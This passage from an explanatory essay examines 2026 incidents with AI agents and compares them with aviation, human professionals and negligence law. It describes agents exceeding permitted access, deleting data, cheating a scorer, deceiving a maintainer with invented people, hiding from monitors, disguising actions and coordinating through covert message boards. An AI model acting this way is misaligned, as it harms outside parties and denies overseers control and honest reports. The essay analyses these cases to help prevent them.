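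METR's catalogue includes only cases in which the agent knows it is overstepping, which the agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't require. If an agent misreads "clear the cache" and wipes a whole drive, that could count as a control incident but would not belong in METR's catalogue.

Reporting remains largely voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies ask companies to share control incidents and near-misses with the government and, where appropriate, to give the public details as early as feasible. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or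 the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These reports go to the authorities, not the public, and misbehavior that causes neither a breach nor measurable harm fits none of the categories.

A short public notice rarely contains enough information to explain why an agent acted as it did. A 2025 proposal for a standard for incident reports divides the possible causes into the system (such as its training data), the circumstances (such as hidden instructions on a web page), and errors of reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, an investigator needs the user's prompts, a log of the agent's actions, its written reasoning, and details of the system and the tools it used. Much of this is private, so under the proposal developers and deployers would keep it and give it to investigators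 on request.

With such a file, an investigator could establish whether an agent wiped a drive because it misread its instructions or because it followed a command on a web page. To estimate how often either happens, the investigator would also need the developer to disclose how many comparable runs it checked and how reliably its monitors catch such an act.

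## Incidents reconstructed: what was foreseen and what was not

A few incidents from 2026 left enough evidence for investigators to work out what happened and why, but not how common such incidents are. The same questions apply to each: what the operator expected, what the agent did, what anyone could have known beforehand, which form of unpredictability it shows, and whether an ordinary engineering fault explains it.

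### The AI Security Institute's hacking test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access, expecting them to download tools. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations.

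AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort, which included trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

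These figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. An evaluator who checked one of those runs at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The five models that never overstepped had only 44 runs between them. By the rule of three, even 44 independent clean runs would be compatible with an overstepping rate of about 7%.

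AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the runs live. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The mistake in the instructions was an ordinary engineering fault, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

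The case mainly shows method unpredictability. AISI knew the agents' goal because it had set that goal, but says their behavior reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI also cautions that its test conditions differed from public release because it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. An agent that believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise would need different training from one that knowingly deceived a real person, though the malicious code was equally dangerous to the maintainer in both cases.

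### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In many training and testing tasks, it gave them neither internet access nor a way to contact each other. But the agents could fetch software from a shared internal store, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned that store into a message board.

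According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began on 12 May with a training task that an agent couldn't finish. The agent needed a file it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By late May, some had used information from this board of notes to reach the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI's repairs also wiped the board, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had built a new board in a different way.

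The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did next. It was written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into production systems and obtained some private data and code.

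Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts, on 19 July, led it to make the connection the next day. According to California's complaint, however, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how to fool an automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. OpenAI could have foreseen this route only if it had known that its agents wanted to cheat and that they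 were wrong about the scorer.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part. One stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but an operator who had read only the refusals would have badly misjudged the group.

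The attack also shows that AI capabilities are hard to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, two days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself in testing. The breach doesn't directly contradict this, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a different, unreleased model. The agents also worked together, and testing agents separately can't show what hundreds of them can do as a group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed.

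### Who could have known

Some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs. One team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym test. They advised that the run did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the crash a week later did not grasp what the board meant. By then, some staff would have been much less surprised by a breach than the people deciding whether to resume testing.

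There was also a clue about which tasks would cause trouble. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many tasks in ExploitGym are impossible to solve in the intended way. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

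OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. "Unexpected" is fair, but "rare" is harder to defend, because agents built a message board in May and another in July, after OpenAI had wiped the first. The factors weren't independent either. In its own review, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication had increased over a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the behaviour.

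OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events up to 13 July, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

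### Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki

Other OpenAI agents had meanwhile been using DseWiki, a public German-language wiki about programming, in a similar way. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there by AI agents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to continue on a backup page.

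The agents needed no special access to post there, because anyone can edit the wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also made about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and exchanged over 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. An agent that can reach a web page can often post to it too, and a rule that let agents read pages but not post would have prevented most of this. The case shows method unpredictability made possible by a fairly ordinary engineering fault.

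Outsiders learned of the wiki episode only in September. OpenAI said it had considered the episode an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks. In a letter to the company, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while" internally. Some of what looked unpredictable to outsiders was therefore already known inside the company but hadn't been published.

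### A security failure or a training failure

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two readings of the Hugging Face incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release for its brief on the incident. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards haven't kept up with capabilities. The more serious reading is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

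Good evidence supports the security reading. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It found afterwards that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions.

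One explanation for why the agents tried at all is their training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine to change it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model. An agent trained this way has learned that obstacles can sometimes be worked around, and it can apply that lesson to obstacles nobody has foreseen.

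Both readings can be true of the same incident, but they lead to different expectations. If the security failure were the only cause, stronger isolation and monitoring would be enough to prevent further incidents. If training also produces the tendency, safeguards make incidents rarer but don't remove their source. Suppose one run in 50 would attack its surroundings if the usual software and instructions were absent. A hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 5,000, or 200 in a million runs.

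The panel also distinguishes these failures from ordinary mistakes. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes it as saying that greater competence often reduces random errors but can make a system better at pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards a goal nobody had given them, which is some evidence against the suggestion by Hägele and colleagues that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents. But the agents weren't perfectly coherent as a group, since some overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to stop.

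The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* says that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control, or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen.

### Deleted data at PocketOS and on users' computers

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to an account published by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to the test copy. The deletion also erased the live data and the backups stored in the same place.

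The mistake did so much damage because of an ordinary engineering fault. The agent had found a credential with far wider powers than the job needed, and the deletion required no confirmation. Anyone who had reviewed this setup could have seen that one wrong command might destroy everything, but not that a login problem would lead the agent to issue it. The case combines method unpredictability with rare-act unpredictability, since agents do routine work of this kind all the time without deleting a company's data.

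Some users of GPT-5.6 lost files in July, a risk OpenAI had partly warned about in the model's system card. It reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, though this was still rare. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the card also describes an agent that had permission to delete three named virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it deleted three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI recommended supervising the model during longer coding jobs.

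That warning describes the PocketOS deletion better than the ones that followed it. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the July deletions most commonly happened when the agent tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. At PocketOS, and with the virtual machines, the agent deleted what it meant to delete but was wrong about whether it should. A user who heeded the warning and gave the agent very precise instructions could still have lost their home folder in July.

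OpenAI had also tested GPT-5.6 for accidental destruction of data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding it and matched GPT-5.5 on a measure that also counted finishing the task. But this test checked whether a model overwrote a user's changes while it worked, not whether it would wipe a home folder. Earlier models relied on extra instructions to be cautious, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to do without them.

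The Decoder reports that OpenAI knew of only "a handful" of these deletions and called them extremely rare. They mostly occurred when users had given the agent full access to their computers without a sandbox or automatic review. Of all these incidents, they come closest to a plain software bug, and OpenAI treated them like one, adding safeguards and steering users towards safer settings. They are also a clear case of rare-act unpredictability.

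### Wrong advice at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 involved much less autonomy. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the colleague's approval. The answer was wrong, the employee followed it, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see.

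The agent changed no settings itself. A person decided whether to act on its advice, as defenders of human approval recommend, but the mistake still reached Meta's systems. The person could not tell that the advice was bad, so this is a case of capability unpredictability. A confident human giving the same advice could have caused the same leak. A colleague who read the answer before it was posted might have caught the mistake, but only if they knew the subject better than the employee who had asked.

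Autonomy mattered far more in the other cases. Almost any competent person would have refused to approve the harmful steps at PocketOS and Hugging Face. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face even wrote in its reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized".

### Predicted in general, missed in particular

Researchers had predicted this general type of event for years. Wiener described a machine that wins on points at the expense of what its makers wanted. About a decade ago, OpenAI published an example in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, says researchers had long warned that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows that pursuit could together lead to a loss of control.

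None of these warnings gave a time, a place or a route. None identified a store of software packages or a forgotten German wiki, and OpenAI couldn't have used them to work out which test to stop. People who knew of the general danger could still be surprised by the particular event. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "absolutely wild" and listed what was surprising about it.

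As with a chess program, the outcome was sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to it. After OpenAI wiped the first message board, an observer who knew that the same kind of agents would face the same impossible tasks could reasonably have expected them to look for another way to communicate, but would have found it much harder to predict which way they would find.

A sceptic can say that all this makes a simple matter sound mysterious. Every case has a loose permission or a missing check that would explain most of the harm:

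| Case | Main form of unpredictability | Simplest change that would probably have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | Method, run-to-run | Internet access only to approved sites |
| Hugging Face | Method, capability | Monitoring the tests, and stopping them in June |
| German wiki | Method | Permission to read web pages but not to post |
| PocketOS | Method, rare act | A credential limited to the test copy, and separate backups |
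| GPT-5.6 deletions | Rare act | A sandbox |
| Meta | Capability | A second expert's review before changing access to data |

Most of these changes are standard precautions against careless employees or buggy programs, and none requires a theory of machine intelligence. On this reading, the incidents happened because organisations gave new software too much access too soon, and similar incidents will become less frequent as people learn to configure it properly.

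Loose permissions largely explain how the harm spread, as the sceptic argues, but not why an agent used them as it did. All seven models in AISI's test could use the open internet, but agents from only two of them used it against real people. AISI notes that giving agents such access had been common practice in testing, so anyone who predicted an incident from every loose permission would nearly always have been wrong.

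The missing check is also easier to identify afterwards. OpenAI tightened its controls after the crash on 4 July, but within days agents had regained internet access by a route the fixes didn't cover. Blocking routes one at a time works only if people find them before the agents do.

The sceptic's best answer is to forbid everything a job doesn't require, which takes much less foresight than blocking particular routes. After the July breach, OpenAI initially cut off all outgoing network access from the affected research environment and removed its software store. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. Such restrictions can contain agents whose methods nobody can predict, but agents had needed the store to get software for their work.

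## Comparison with human professionals and other hazardous technologies

Organisations already depend on people whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot with a valid licence and medical certificate waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. Regulators still allowed co-pilots to fly, but recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times.

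Human professionals show all four forms of unpredictability, and society still relies on them. If that is acceptable, unpredictability alone is not a reason to keep an AI system out of use. The comparison then depends on whether the arrangements that make human professionals manageable also work for AI.

### What makes people manageable

People are manageable largely because they follow norms that nobody has to write down. A hospital doesn't have to tell a new nurse not to invent colleagues to win an argument. Language models learn many of these norms from human writing. In AISI's hacking test, most of the models left real people alone without being told to, but two did not.

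Licensing relies on inferring general competence from a limited test. A driving test lasts less than an hour, but it gives some evidence of how a driver will handle thousands of situations it leaves out, because human skills tend to occur together. This inference is weaker for AI systems because their capabilities are more uneven. A licensed driver also remains the same person after the test, whereas a developer may replace a tested model within months.

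Professionals know they can lose their income, licence or liberty. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so penalties have to fall on the companies that build and run it. People also work more slowly than agents, so their mistakes affect fewer cases before someone notices. A clerk who misunderstands a refund policy might issue 40 wrong refunds before a customer complains, while an agent could issue 40,000 overnight.

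Other differences favor AI. Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent from the same point 32 times to see how often it recovered, but a hospital can't test a surgeon by repeating the same operation on the same patient. Developers can also read an agent's written reasoning, replay a million past conversations before release, and apply one correction to every copy. For a narrow job with plenty of test data, an AI system could well be more predictable than the person it replaces. A useful comparison would cover how often each makes errors on that job and how bad the worst errors are.

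### A thousand copies of one expert

Human errors also differ from person to person, which limits how many people make the same error at once. Suppose a warning about a new drug reaches 1,000 clinics, and the doctor at each clinic has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. About ten clinics will get it wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If all 1,000 clinics instead rely on copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of misreading the warning everywhere, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do.

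Most cases lie in between. If *N* systems each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two failures is *ρ*, the number of failures has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

For the clinics, this is about 3 when failures are independent, 32 when *ρ* is 0.1, and 99 when *ρ* is 1, although the average failure rate is the same in all three cases. Correlation also makes a second opinion less useful. Two independent doctors would both misread the warning once in 10,000 cases, but two copies of the model that always fail together would do so once in 100.

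The drawback of consistency is therefore that copies of an agent fail on the same tasks. If an agent always solves the same 80% of its tasks, 1,000 copies given the same new task will all succeed or all fail. If the agent instead has an 80% chance of solving each task, about 800 of the copies will succeed.

Using several different models reduces the risk of failure less than it seems to. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Language models that learned from much the same text are unlikely to fail more independently than the students' programs did.

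Conventional software and human experts can also fail in correlated ways. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Doctors spent decades advising parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. With AI, many more decisions can depend on the same judgement, since a thousand clinics that once relied on different doctors can all use identical software.

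### Cockpits, control rooms and reactors

Pilots worked with semi-autonomous machines long before language models existed. In *Automation Surprises* (1997), Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described crews who couldn't tell what the automation was doing, why, or what it would do next. Such surprises arise when a system changes its behavior without a direct command and gives little indication of the change, and its users only partly understand the system.

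An Air Inter flight that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people, probably began with this kind of misunderstanding. The most likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode, in which the same digits set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep.

The cockpit research suggests that many surprises from AI agents will come from assumptions they don't state. The PocketOS agent assumed that a storage volume belonged only to the test copy, and stating that assumption before the deletion might have saved the data. But a pilot can learn all of an autopilot's modes because they are fixed and listed in a manual, while nobody can write such a list for an agent that composes its own plan.

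In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how automation affects the people who supervise it. She observed that designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest, usually the hardest part, to the operator. The operator loses skill through lack of practice, yet is expected to take over when something unusual happens. People are also poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

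If she is right, supervision of AI agents will get worse as the agents get better. The programmers who became less careful after seeing correct work are an early sign of this, and over time automation bias could combine with a loss of skill. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because operators have to keep a chemical plant under control while they work out what is wrong, whereas a supervisor can often pause a coding agent. A second AI system can also watch the first without getting bored, although it may have the same blind spots.

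The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In complex systems, parts interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. In tightly coupled systems, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will inevitably have serious accidents, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

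OpenAI's software store became a message board because two parts of a system interacted in a way nobody had planned, which is close to what Perrow described. Tight coupling fits PocketOS, where one command destroyed the live data and the backups together. It fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, since OpenAI's staff had noticed the message board more than a month before. Perrow's theory also gives no accident rate, so it is hard to test. The accidents he described start with parts that fail or interact by chance, whereas an AI system can look for another way around a restriction after engineers block the first.

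### One failure in a billion hours

Industries certify dangerous equipment without claiming to foresee everything it will do. According to Rabanser and colleagues, certification requires a system to behave consistently, degrade predictably under stress and limit the severity of its failures. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, and aviation regulators require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures and turbulence. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

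Regulators reached that number by working backwards. The historical record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a budget of one per ten million hours for all systems together. Assuming about 100 different ways in which systems might cause a catastrophe, each could have a hundredth of the budget:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

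Showing with 95% confidence that an AI agent meets this standard would require three billion hours of testing without a catastrophe, by the rule of three. That is about 342,000 years for one agent. A single catastrophe during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Unlike aircraft, a million copies of an AI agent can run in parallel, completing three billion hours of testing in about four months. At a dollar an hour, the trial would cost $3 billion. But the hours are useful evidence only if the test conditions resemble real use. A million copies working through the same 10,000 tasks mostly provide evidence about those tasks, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. By the time the trial ended, the developer might have a new model ready, which would need its own trial.

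Aircraft engineers couldn't meet the target through testing alone either, so they combine systems whose failure rates they can measure. If each of three backup systems fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion. Verifying the 1,000-hour rate takes about 3,000 hours of testing per system. But the calculation doesn't hold if the systems share a cause of failure. If just 1% of failures affect all three at once, the combined rate is about one in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times the target. Three copies of an AI model checking each other's work could easily have far more than 1% of their failures in common.

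Software has long been hard to certify by failure rate, because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Aviation regulators therefore examine how developers wrote it and require them to trace the code to written requirements. They also require flight-critical software to run deterministically. A language model meets neither condition, because nobody wrote its rules and the same input can produce different outputs.

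Limiting the consequences of failure transfers much better to AI systems. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, and the payment system rejects anything beyond $5,000 a day. The shop can then lose at most $5,000 a day in refunds, whatever the agent does and for whatever reason. If the shop can tolerate losing that much one day in 100, 300 clean trial days are enough. This works as long as the payment system enforces the limit and the agent has no other way to do damage. An agent with open internet access could do damage in too many other ways for anyone to say how bad its worst day would be.

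### Normal technology, or something that looks for gaps

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, are the best-known defenders of the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they liken AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect safety requirements to slow its adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. They argue that people can use audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes to control systems that outperform them. Other industries already use many of these methods.

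A technology that is "normal" in this sense can still do harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists the main risks on this view as uneven adoption, brittle deployment, automation bias and the spread of powerful capabilities to more people. Narayanan and Kapoor added in a 2025 follow-up essay that a normal technology can still have unpredictable effects on society. Their view would lead one to expect accidents like the deletion at PocketOS and the bad advice at Meta.

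The argument about slow adoption is less reassuring for the most serious incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own research environment, where the company could give agents a harder task without first gaining a customer's trust or a regulator's approval.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues think the comparison doesn't hold for AI agents with goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that current training methods may produce such agents, with self-preservation among their goals, and that people could lose control of them once the agents became more capable than humans. Bengio and colleagues propose building AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world.

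The argument matters for safety engineering because failure targets assume that hazards occur by chance. Suppose that a barrier has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving way to any one attempt. Against random faults, that may be good enough. If 1,200 agents each try a different route, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

and an agent that succeeds can tell the others. Banks and prisons also have to plan for people who search for gaps, so this isn't unprecedented. But guards and auditors can usually imagine what a thief would try, and Bengio's concern is with agents whose strategies their overseers can't imagine. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, describes a milder form of the problem in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Purser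 says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do.

The two camps disagree more about timing than about principle. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with forecasters who expect very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagree about how soon to expect it and how much ordinary controls can handle before then.

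The agents of 2026 support each side in part. People stopped them with familiar security measures, but only after agents had found a way around OpenAI's first fixes. The Federation of American Scientists, in a report funded by the Future of Life Institute, suggests asking what evidence would count against a policy's assumptions and whether it would arrive in time to change course. This test is harder for the normal-technology view to meet, because the clearest evidence against that view would be an agent that nobody could stop, and by then it could be too late to change course.

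### What the law expects people to foresee

Courts have long had to decide how much a careful person should have foreseen. To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the kind of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. An article on Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people who have no contract with it.

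One way of judging whether a defendant was careless comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of destroying $1 million worth of data. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so leaving out a $50,000 backup system would be negligent. But *P* is the probability that a reasonable company would have estimated at the time. If nobody had any reason to suspect that agents delete data, the company may not be liable.

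Courts don't require anyone to have foreseen the exact chain of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Britain's highest court found for the boy because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

That reasoning helps victims when it is applied to AI agents. For example, the loss of data at PocketOS was foreseeable, even if the login problem that led to it wasn't. Following common practice is also not a complete defence in the United States. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter.

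The case is harder when agents working on a test attack an outside company. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that fraud by AI agents is already "readily foreseeable" because researchers have seen models deceive people in tests. By the same logic, each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, and OpenAI's internal alerts in June would count against it more than any general warning would.

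Even so, a victim has to prove what the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Some losses may also fall outside negligence law. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, but the company still has to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. Much of the cost of a breach like Hugging Face's could be this kind of loss.

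An employer often has to pay for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer was careful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI system currently has no legal duties to breach, so an employer that uses one isn't liable under this rule for the harm it causes.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier to prove. A victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong for a person, or clearly malfunctioned in some other way. He prefers this to strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was, partly because strict liability could discourage developers from offering useful capabilities that a few people misuse. But he warns that any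 liability gives developers a reason not to look for risks, since a test that reveals a danger also makes it foreseeable. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers are investigating.

Proposed laws differ on how much liability should depend on foreseeability. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft from March 2026, would keep it central, with a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would instead make developers liable when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would impose strict liability for catastrophes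 and bar the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released in December 2026. The act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would need to pass Congress and survive a possible presidential veto, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

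"Unintended" covers more than "unforeseeable". OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, whether or not it should have seen the attack coming. Foreseeability would still matter if victims also had to prove carelessness. Otherwise, a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, and would have to pay for the harm, much as an employer pays for harm its staff cause.

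If only third parties are covered, Hugging Face and the owners of the German wiki would clearly qualify. PocketOS might not, because it was using the agent itself, but the car-rental businesses that relied on its records might qualify. In AISI's test, Anthropic had built the model that deceived the open-source maintainer, but AISI chose to switch off the filters and connect the model to the internet. A rule that holds only the developer liable would give the organisation that made those choices less reason to be careful.
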